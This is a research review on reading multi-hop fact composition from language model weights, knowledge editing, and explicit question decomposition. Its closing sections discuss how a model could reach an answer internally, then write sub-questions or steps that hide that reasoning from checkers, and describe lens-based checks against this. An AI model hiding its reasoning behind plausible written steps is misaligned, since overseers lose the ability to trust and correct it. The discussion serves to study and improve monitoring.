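A model's weights contain general mechanisms, such as whatever maps "spider" to a leg count, but nothing specific to the question of how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The steps occur only when the model processes the question and uses some of these mechanisms in a certain order. From the weights alone, a researcher can at best work out that a certain kind of input would lead to one lookup and then another.

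### Two stored facts and the join between them

A toy model with two small matrices shows why finding the stored facts isn't enough. Its input is (1, 0) for spinning webs or (0, 1) for making honey, and its output is (1, 0) for eight legs or (0, 1) for six. Matrix $A$ turns the activity into a pair of numbers that stands for the animal, (1, 0) for a spider and (0, 1) for a bee. A second matrix turns the animal into a leg count, and there are two versions of it:

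$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$B_1$ needs a spider in the form (1, 0), while $B_2$ needs it in the form (0, 1). Both store the correct leg counts. If a question names the spider and the model converts the name into the form that its second matrix needs, both versions answer 8. But the web-spinning question gives

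$$B_1 A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the first version answers 8 and the second answers 6. If $s_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that $A$ produces for a spider and $s_{\text{in}}$ is the one that the second matrix needs, the score for "8" is the dot product $s_{\text{in}} \cdot s_{\text{out}}$, which is 1 for $B_1$ and 0 for $B_2$. Small transformers trained on invented facts failed in much the same way. Their activation for a bridge entity looked nothing like the activation for its name until researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights.

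In the toy model, we can check whether the facts chain by multiplying the matrices, without running the model. In a transformer, the two lookups may happen at different token positions, and attention determines for each input whether the result of the first reaches the second. The layers in between are nonlinear, so they may amplify "spider" in one context and suppress it in another. The weights may also contain a third matrix that maps web-spinning directly to 8. The weights contain all these routes at once, and how much each contributes depends on the question.

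### Splitting weight matrices into pieces

Nobody labels the matrices of a real model, so the first task is to find the parts that store anything recognisable. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a method for this called adversarial parameter decomposition. It comes from a project led by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

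$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how much of the direction $v_c$ its input contains and adds that much of $u_c$ to the output. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact.

The difficulty is that many different sums give the same matrix. The toy's matrix $A$, for example, equals both

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

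The sum on the left has one piece for spiders and one for bees, while both pieces on the right mix the two animals. The left-hand sum is the better description because answering the web-spinning question requires only one of its pieces, but both of the pieces on the right. Braun and colleagues' method applies the same criterion to a whole network. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which should be removable from the weights without harm whenever the prompt doesn't require it.

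The method searches for such pieces by repeating four steps:

1. Run some text through the model. A second network examines the activations and assigns each piece a causal importance $g_c$ at every token position, from 0 (the model can do without it here) to 1 (the model needs it).
2. Multiply each piece by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish.
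3. Choose these factors in two ways, once at random and once by searching for the combination that changes the model's output the most.
4. Adjust the pieces and the second network to reduce the total loss.

The loss has five terms, each with its own weighting:

$$L = L_{\text{random}} + L_{\text{adversarial}} + L_{\text{importance}} + L_{\text{frequency}} + L_{\Delta}.$$

The first two terms measure how far the output differs from the original model's under the two kinds of removal. $L_{\text{importance}}$ penalises every piece that the second network rates as needed. $L_{\text{frequency}}$ adds a penalty for pieces that are needed on many inputs, which encourages the method to split pieces that do several unrelated jobs. $L_{\Delta}$ keeps the remainder small.

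The adversarial search guards against explanations that match the model's output without showing how the model works. For example, someone could invent a separate piece for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unimportant everywhere else. This lookup table would match the model perfectly on each text when all the other pieces were removed. But the search also restores arbitrary mixtures of the pieces marked as unimportant, which would ruin the output.

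### What the pieces showed in a small model

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 had any effect. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces but without the remainder, and 2.84 when unimportant pieces were removed at random. The original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training, so the pieces leave out much of what it learned later. The decomposition also failed under a longer adversarial search. The KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still matter a great deal.

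The main alternative is a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate a layer while using only a few of its units at a time. When each method was trained on its usual objective, the decomposition lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on. A more lasting difference was in how the methods used extra parts. The transcoders split broad units into ever narrower ones, but the decomposition used about the same number of parts whether it was allowed half or four times the standard number. This suggests that the number of parts it uses reflects something about the model and not just how many it is allowed.

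Braun and colleagues came close to reading a join from the weights, as in the toy. An attention layer compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions and attends according to how strongly they match. For each pair of query and key pieces, the researchers computed the dot product of the pieces' output vectors, adjusted for the distance between tokens. The calculation used only weights, apart from the sign of each piece's typical activation. In several attention heads, one pair matched most strongly at short distances, which suggested that it directs attention to recent tokens. When the researchers removed that pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

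To study whole computations, Braun and colleagues had to pick a prompt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One route carries information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and another responds to the verb "lost" and makes object pronouns more likely. Six pieces along these routes were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, but an adversarial mixture of the other pieces lowered it to below 0.0005. A version that resisted such mixtures better, though still imperfectly, needed 150 pieces. They believe that much of the research on small subnetworks has the same weakness, because researchers test the subnetworks only with everything else removed.

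The paper's closest example of a multi-step procedure is closing a bracket. Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">". Attention in layer 1 brings information about the open bracket to the "v" position, which helps layer 2 attend more specifically to an opening bracket, so the two layers work partly in sequence. The evidence for this sequence comes from a diagram of one prompt, and the procedure involves punctuation that is visible in the text. None of the paper's cases is a multi-hop factual question, which a model this small would probably answer badly.

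Braun and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output direction with the one for the token "o". The model then predicted surprised faces. For comparison, they fine-tuned small additions to the same weight matrix to produce the same behaviour. An addition trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on ten examples did better on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. They say they picked this case because the model had pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons, so most behaviours would be harder to edit.

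Although the pieces are made of weights, most of the method requires running the model. It fits the pieces on text and rates their importance from activations. Researchers work out what a piece does by looking at passages where it matters, and they draw a separate diagram for each prompt. The diagrams show estimates of how strongly one piece influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's answer from a diagram alone.

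### Translating weights into words

A simpler approach translates the weights directly into vocabulary. Dar and colleagues proposed in 2022 that researchers could interpret all of a transformer's weights this way. For a piece that writes the vector $u$, the product $W_U u$ gives a score for every token, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. An attention head that copies and transforms information with the matrix $W_{OV}$ gives a whole table:

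$$T = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E.$$

$W_E$ holds the network's starting vector for each token. The entry of the matrix $T$ in the row for "8" and the column for "spider" estimates, without running a prompt, how much attending to "spider" would raise the score for "8".

The table has the same weakness as the logit lens in the middle layers. It can also hide a failed join. In the toy model with $B_2$, someone could correctly label both the output of $A$ and the input to $B_2$ as "spider", although the two vectors have a dot product of zero. Researchers therefore have to compare the vectors themselves, not just the words.

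The Jacobian lens is more reliable there, but researchers have to run prompts to compute it. Once they have its directions, they can test how the weights respond to them without running further text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how strongly the next layer's feedforward part responds to a direction $v$:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}(v) \rVert}{\text{median over random directions } r \text{ of } \lVert \text{MLP}(r) \rVert}.$$

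The gain for lens directions rose to about 10 in the middle layers, while the gain for the directions in which individual neurons write their output stayed near 1 throughout. A further analysis found that directions aligned with the lens connect to the weights of more neurons, and more strongly, than other directions do.

Some attention heads also pass lens directions on to later positions intact. Anthropic's researchers used the weights to find the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best, then switched them off. At the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, versus 2% for the random heads.

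These measurements help explain how the same swap from "France" to "China" could change the model's answer about a capital, a language or a continent. Many later components respond to the lens directions, so a bridge entity in this form can serve as input to many different lookups. But a high gain does not show which lookup will follow. The test also feeds each direction to a layer on its own, whereas real activations contain much else that could change the response.

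### Whether single neurons are readable

Every feedforward layer already comes in pieces that nobody has to learn. Each neuron has a fixed output vector $u_i$, and the layer adds

$$F = \sum_i a_i u_i$$

to the residual stream, where the activation $a_i$ depends on the input. If most neurons had one recognisable job, researchers could read the weights without a separate decomposition. For years, most of them thought this was hopeless, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one.

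*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged this view. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. On this account, many apparent mixtures are concepts that grew from a common origin during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

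Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selectively used parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a vague description would often be enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features that many researchers had adopted instead.

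*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a prompt about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. Its output for these otherwise unrelated prompts is "John" in both cases (the tool is John the Ripper). In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

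Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the test of switching off weak activations on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

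Both sides can be right, because a model can have readable neurons and still need thousands of them for each token. The evidence that many neurons have recognisable outputs is now fairly good. For multi-hop questions, the number of neurons involved is the greater obstacle. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. The fact that spiders have eight legs is therefore unlikely to be stored in one place, and a researcher would have to find how one scattered group of neurons feeds another. Reading an output vector also has limits. The John neuron's weights show that it writes "John", but Shone and Dunlap needed prompts to find out when.

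Weights are easier to read when the aim is to find what has changed between two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced. Comparing two versions lets an auditor ignore everything they share, but this isn't possible for abilities that a model acquired in pretraining.

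None of this work recovers the procedure for a multi-hop question from a language model's parameters without running the model on the question. The tree-climbing transformer described earlier is a partial exception, but it was trained on a single, much simpler symbolic task, and its analysts also ran it on examples. Even the 67-million-parameter model has up to 50 million pairs of active pieces that a researcher might check for alignment. An aligned pair would be only a possible step until the researcher also knew when attention connects the two pieces.

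### Changing a fact and watching what follows

We can test whether a model combines facts, without reading its whole procedure, by editing one stored fact, as in the earlier example of giving spiders six legs. If the model does combine facts, changing its stored British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse.

A widely used method, ROME, makes this kind of edit by adding a rank-one piece to a feedforward matrix:

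$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

Here $k$ is the matrix's input when the model reads the subject's name, and $v^*$ is an output that leads to the new answer. Multiplying $W_{\text{new}}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The matrix $C$ summarises typical inputs and limits the edit's effect on other facts. The edit takes full effect only when the input is close to $k$. In a two-hop question, the subject of the second fact is the bridge entity, whose name does not appear in the question, so the edited layer may receive an input quite different from $k$.

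In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested several editing methods on questions with two to four hops. They kept only questions for which GPT-J could recall every original fact, and changed one to four facts in each chain. They asked each question in three phrasings and counted it as correct if the model answered any of them correctly.

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, plain prompt | Multi-hop, with chain of thought |
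|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fall from 40.5% to about 7% does not clearly show that GPT-J had been using memorised answers all along, because much of it must come from edits that work for a direct question and fail in other settings. In the last column, the model writes out the intermediate answer, so it no longer has to combine the facts internally. A usable edit should then have brought its score back to nearly 39.5%, but with ROME the score reached only half of that.

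He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, varied the depth of the edit. They used ROME to change either the first or the second fact of a two-hop question, again in GPT-J, and told the model to answer without intermediate reasoning. "Recalled" is how often the model gave the new fact when asked a rephrased single-hop question.

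| Edited layer | First fact: recalled | First fact: two-hop | Second fact: recalled | Second fact: two-hop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

For the first fact, edits to later layers worked worse, but that may only be because the model recalled them less often. The second fact is more informative, because moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 more than doubled two-hop accuracy even though it cut recall by about two thirds. We would expect this if GPT-J looks up the second fact in its upper layers, after it has found the bridge entity. However, these accuracies reflect only about 14 and 36 correct answers out of 359.

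Placing copies of the edit in six layers raised accuracy on the second fact to 39.8%, which fits the idea that a fact needs a copy in the upper layers before it can serve as a second hop. But a simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the model gives the edited answer too readily. If the edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain and the question asks which country has the world's tallest building, "Spain" is the correct two-hop answer, so a model that says "Spain" too often will score well without combining the two facts.

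He and colleagues found that edited models overuse the new answer. With six copies, GPT-J's accuracy on the unedited first hop fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, and in a separate test the share of related facts left intact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. Edits to the first fact don't have this problem, because the correct two-hop answer isn't the one the edit inserted. For example, if the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the correct two-hop answer is France. Extra copies didn't improve the results for these edits. The 28.3% for a single edit at layer 5 is therefore better evidence that GPT-J sometimes composes facts than the 39.8%.

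Newer methods carry edits over to multi-hop questions more successfully because they train the model to do so. *CaKE* (2025) describes a method that trains on two-hop questions and also improves answers to longer ones. In one example, an edit changed Eddie Mathews's citizenship from American to British, which made London the correct answer to a follow-up question. The model answered "London" after a CaKE edit, "Moscow" after a MEMIT edit, and "Birmingham" after an edit with another method, AlphaEdit. The bridge entity was also more strongly represented after the CaKE edit. Because this training teaches the model to use the new fact in a chain, its success is weaker evidence of how the model was using the old one.

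## What the findings mean for explicit question decomposition

The methods described so far try to uncover steps a model takes without writing them down. The alternative is to have the model write the steps as separate questions. In 2018 the research organisation Ought began a project on this idea, which it calls factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can delegate in the same way. Two levels down there are up to 10,000 copies, most of whom know nothing about the original question.

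Explicit question decomposition is meant to improve a model's answers and to let people check its reasoning, since each sub-question and answer is written down and small enough to judge separately. A model that already decomposes questions internally may gain less accuracy from this procedure, and its reasoning is harder to check this way because some of its steps may not be written down.

### Accuracy with and without written steps

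Early language models did much better at arithmetic when they wrote out the steps. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, nested arithmetic such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). On the simplest expressions, GPT-3 got 66% right when it wrote out each stage and 15% when it answered immediately. With three levels of nesting, the scores fell to 17% and 1.6%, and a single mistake often carried through to the final answer. Writing out steps made little difference on word problems, where GPT-3 stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing.

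Wei and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared once models had enough training on the task. They used questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and comparing. People wrote the sub-questions, so a model couldn't fail by splitting a question badly. In the basic procedure, the model answered the sub-questions in order, inserting each answer into the next sub-question. The table shows how often two 7-billion-parameter models gave exactly the expected answer on HotpotQA after fine-tuning.

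| What the model received | Alpaca | LLaMA |
|---|---:|---:|
| The plain question | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Sub-questions, one at a time | 54.8% | 53.4% |
| Sub-questions, with all steps and earlier answers | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| The question, with labels for the types of step | 57.0% | 60.9% |

Written sub-questions helped only when there was little training data. Fine-tuning on plain questions outperformed them within 250 examples in one comparison and within 1,000 in another.

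Wrong answers to early sub-questions caused 40% of the procedure's sampled failures. Another 42% came from faulty annotations or from acceptable answers missing from the dataset's list. Excluding that 42%, about two thirds of the failures came from wrong early answers that carried over into later steps.

The fine-tuned version was also at a disadvantage because the dataset gave no correct answers for the intermediate steps, and the training signal couldn't pass back through the answers the model had written. Training therefore improved only the last step, while the plain-question model learned the whole task at once. The comparison shows that this way of training on sub-questions was poor, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

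### Whether the models had learned to decompose

Shortcuts could also explain the scores that led Wei and colleagues to conclude that models learn decompositions implicitly. This is a particular concern with HotpotQA, where Tang and colleagues found systems answering questions correctly but getting the sub-questions wrong. To support their conclusion, Wei and colleagues would have needed to ask their fine-tuned models the sub-questions, or test the models on combinations that no shortcut could solve.

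Later work gives the idea somewhat better support. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used written decomposition to produce training data for direct answers. One example question is "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model answers "King George III" to the first sub-question and "1820" to the second. It then trains on the original question and the answer 1820, without the steps in between.

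This helps if the composed answers are more accurate than the model's direct ones. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model gets at least one sub-question wrong, and $\xi$ the probability that the combined answer would be wrong even if every sub-answer were right. A sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon + \xi < \text{error rate of direct answers}.$$

The models improved on questions with two to four hops, but training on their own direct answers helped little. Accuracy on four-hop questions rose even when the training data contained only two- and three-hop questions. The models may therefore have learned something general about combining facts, but this result is not conclusive, because the questions came with passages, and a shortcut that works on three hops may also work on four.

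In another experiment, Shin and colleagues taught a model 119 text-processing commands, then trained it to join them into longer programs, but left 30 of the commands out of that second stage. The model got 88% of new programs right when their commands had all appeared in that stage, and 46% when none had. Knowing a command wasn't enough to use it reliably with others, much as small transformers couldn't use a fact as a second hop without having seen it in that role. The parallel is loose because a program lists its commands in order, so the model was writing down its steps.

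### Current models

Written sub-questions no longer help the strongest models much on ordinary multi-hop questions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions. The models had to answer from memory, and received either the plain question, the question with a complete plan of sub-questions, or the sub-questions one at a time in separate calls. The researchers had checked every plan by hand. The table gives accuracy on two of the six benchmarks.

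| Model | Bamboogle: plain | With plan | One at a time | MuSiQue: plain | With plan | One at a time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 23.0% | 25.8% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 24.5% | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

GPT-5.1 gains little from someone else's plan, but this doesn't confirm Madhwal and colleagues' suggestion that frontier models "have internalized the necessary reasoning chains". GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort even in the plain condition, so it could have split the question up in its chain of thought before answering. The weaker models' gains may also overstate the benefit of a plan, because the prompts with a plan included worked examples and the plain prompts did not.

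Sub-questions can still reveal errors. Madhwal and colleagues compared each model's plain answer with the answer it reached using the plan, and treated any disagreement as a warning. On Bamboogle, this detected GPT-5.1's mistakes much better than asking the model whether it was sure (F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.47). On another benchmark, CRAG, asking worked better, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer with and without the plan. The comparison used more than five times as many tokens as a plain answer. In some disagreements, the plain answer was correct but the sub-answers were wrong, which again suggests that models take shortcuts.

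### Tasks that still benefit from splitting

Splitting a task helps most when it is too large for a model to handle at once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that lets GPT-5 write code to search a long prompt and call itself on parts of it. On four long-context tasks, this method beat the coding assistant Claude Code by a median of 13%. Its margin over another system that could also make sub-calls was 130%, so performance depends on how a system splits a task as well as whether it can.

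The most extreme case is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which reports a perfect solution to a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with more than a million steps. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake ($0.99^{100}$) and practically no chance of completing a million. The system instead treats each step as a separate task and collects answers until one is ahead by $k$ votes. If $p$ is the chance that a vote is right, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes agree with each other, then

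$$P(\text{wrong answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, a wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, which gives a 99% chance of a perfect run over a million steps. Real votes aren't independent, so the system also discards responses that show signs of errors that votes might share. Voting works here because the task has small steps with definite answers. The puzzle also has a known procedure, so we learn little from this success about finding good sub-questions for an open problem.

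Models still struggle with explicit question decomposition. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes a system in which an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best 32-billion-parameter competitor on two benchmarks by spreading its work over separate threads. The system used about 13 times as many tokens and relied on human-written examples of good decompositions.

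Written steps also help with search, because a search engine can't use a bridge entity that exists only in the model's activations. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) notes that a sub-question can fail to find the right passages if it leaves out the previous answer. For example, a search for "What year did he die?" needs "King George III" in place of "he".

### Reasoning that people can check

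Written steps help a checker only if the model relied on them. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. They compared three methods:

- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in ordinary prose, then answers.
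- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes sub-questions and answers them, all in one context.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes sub-questions, and separate calls answer each one without seeing the original question. The model can then revise the remaining sub-questions to include those answers. A final call receives the original question with all the sub-answers and chooses an answer.

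The researchers tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at different points and asking for an answer. They also inserted a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite everything after it, and checked whether the final answer changed. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so a reader couldn't see that it had caused any loss of accuracy.

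| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in fresh contexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering sub-questions in fresh contexts lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with chain of thought, but the model still did better than when it was given worked examples and answered directly (79.7%). Some of the loss probably came from sub-questions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated such a question instead of rewording it.

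The last row of the table is the best evidence for fresh contexts. When the model wrote sub-questions in a single context, the wrong suggestion reduced its accuracy even more than with ordinary chain of thought. Fresh contexts reduced the loss by hiding the suggestion from the calls that answered the sub-questions. The remaining loss of 9.2 points is unsurprising, because the calls that split the question and chose the final answer could still see the suggestion.

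The inserted mistakes are harder to interpret. A model that corrects a mistake in the following steps will keep its answer, which lowers its faithfulness score on this test. A model has less chance to notice the mistake in a fresh context. So part of what Radhakrishnan and colleagues count as faithfulness is the spread of errors, which Wei and colleagues count as a weakness. But fresh contexts can't explain most of the difference, since sub-questions in a single context were nearly as sensitive to mistakes.

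Fresh contexts can also keep models from learning shortcuts during training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one small transformer on complete chains of arithmetic steps and another on the same steps in isolated contexts. Both scored at least 99.6% on chains no longer than the longest in training. On chains 25% to 50% longer than that, the model trained on isolated contexts scored 99.3% and the other scored 24.5%. A model that sees the whole chain can learn to copy a number that happens to match the answer, but the isolated contexts don't include that number. These models had six layers and learned a single artificial task, so the difference may be much smaller in large language models.

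### How much fits inside one sub-question

All of this assumes that the model reaches its answer mainly through the written steps. A model that can chain several facts internally could settle on an answer before writing anything, then write steps that lead to that answer. It could also take several unwritten steps within a single sub-question. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

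Factored cognition doesn't remove this problem, because the model sees the whole question in the call that splits it up. If it has already settled on an answer at that point, it can choose sub-questions that favour that answer, and every sub-answer may still be true. On some tasks, Astra could also finish a whole piece without writing anything. Each assistant in Ought's thought experiment works for 15 minutes, and Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is most likely 15 to 40 minutes, though it varies enormously between types of task.

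An obvious reply is that smaller sub-questions leave less room for hidden reasoning. This is true in one sense and almost false in another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform between readable steps. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of

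$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, this comes to 11,662. With only 128 tokens, it is still 11,462, or less than 2% lower. A short sub-question therefore gives the model almost as much hidden computation per token as a long one.

Asking a small sub-question in a fresh context gives the model less information. A model that sees only "How big is an average Great Dane?" doesn't know what the answer is for, so it can't adjust the size to suit a conclusion. Isolating a sub-question therefore matters more than shortening it. Splitting further also exposes steps that would otherwise stay hidden. "How big is Scooby Doo's breed?" contains an unstated bridge entity, but asking for the breed first makes the model write "Great Dane". However, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that very fine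 splitting wastes computation on repeatedly summarising and passing on results.

The reply also depends on the pieces being text that people can understand. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose rules for when a written step counts as a readable break in the computation. The model must have learned to write such text by imitating material people can understand, such as prose or code. Its developers must not have added outputs without an established human meaning, or trained it to use words as a code for its activations. By this measure, the depth of computation between readable breaks has grown slowly in open models in recent years, but it could be much greater in models that feed their activations back into themselves.

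Developers can calculate this depth before training a model, so it's useful for decisions about architecture. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect it, even if the model's reasoning becomes illegible. A low depth limits how much a model can do between written steps, though it doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand those steps.

### Comparing written steps with decoded ones

A checker with access to the model's activations could look for steps missing from the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, Claude did mental arithmetic while copying a sentence, and anyone reading only the copied sentence would have missed the calculation.

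Suppose someone asks whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. A checker could apply a lens at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. If the lens shows "no" far more strongly than it does for similar questions whose answer is "yes", the model may have reached an answer early. The checker could also look for "kangaroo" in the lens output while the model answers the sub-question about the size of a Great Dane. In a fresh context, "kangaroo" shouldn't appear, and if it does, information from the original question has probably reached the model.

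Finding "Great Dane" in the model's activations before the model writes it is better evidence that the written step reflects an internal one than finding it afterward. Once the model has written the breed, a lens will probably find it in the activations whatever process led the model to write it, so a match at that point is weak evidence.

A mismatch wouldn't prove that the written reasoning is false either. An early "no" may be a first guess that the model then tests properly. To find out, the checker could swap "no" for "yes" in the activations and see whether the written steps change. If they change to support the new verdict, the verdict probably influenced them. If the model still writes the same sizes and concludes that the dog doesn't fit, the early guess probably had little influence, provided the swap changed the representation the model was using. A lens also can't rule out hidden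 steps.

Removing decodable concepts harmed Claude's performance on school mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps, which is some evidence that written steps can help the model reach its answer.

### Transparent decomposition or end-to-end training

Researchers disagree about whether capable AI systems will keep splitting work into readable pieces. Those who expect this to continue point out that models became much better at reasoning by imitating the steps people write. They expect written reasoning, tools and delegation to gain a larger advantage over immediate answers as tasks get longer, even though models will come to answer any particular question with fewer written steps. They also expect the steps to stay largely readable when models are trained on whole tasks, because models are first trained on human text.

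Others expect explicit decomposition to give way to end-to-end training, which rewards a model for the final result regardless of the steps it took. Nothing in such training favours steps that people can follow, and rewarding short responses encourages a model to plan internally. Early agents that delegated work to copies of themselves, such as Auto-GPT, worked badly. On this view, a company that can train its own models will do so instead of designing elaborate procedures around them.

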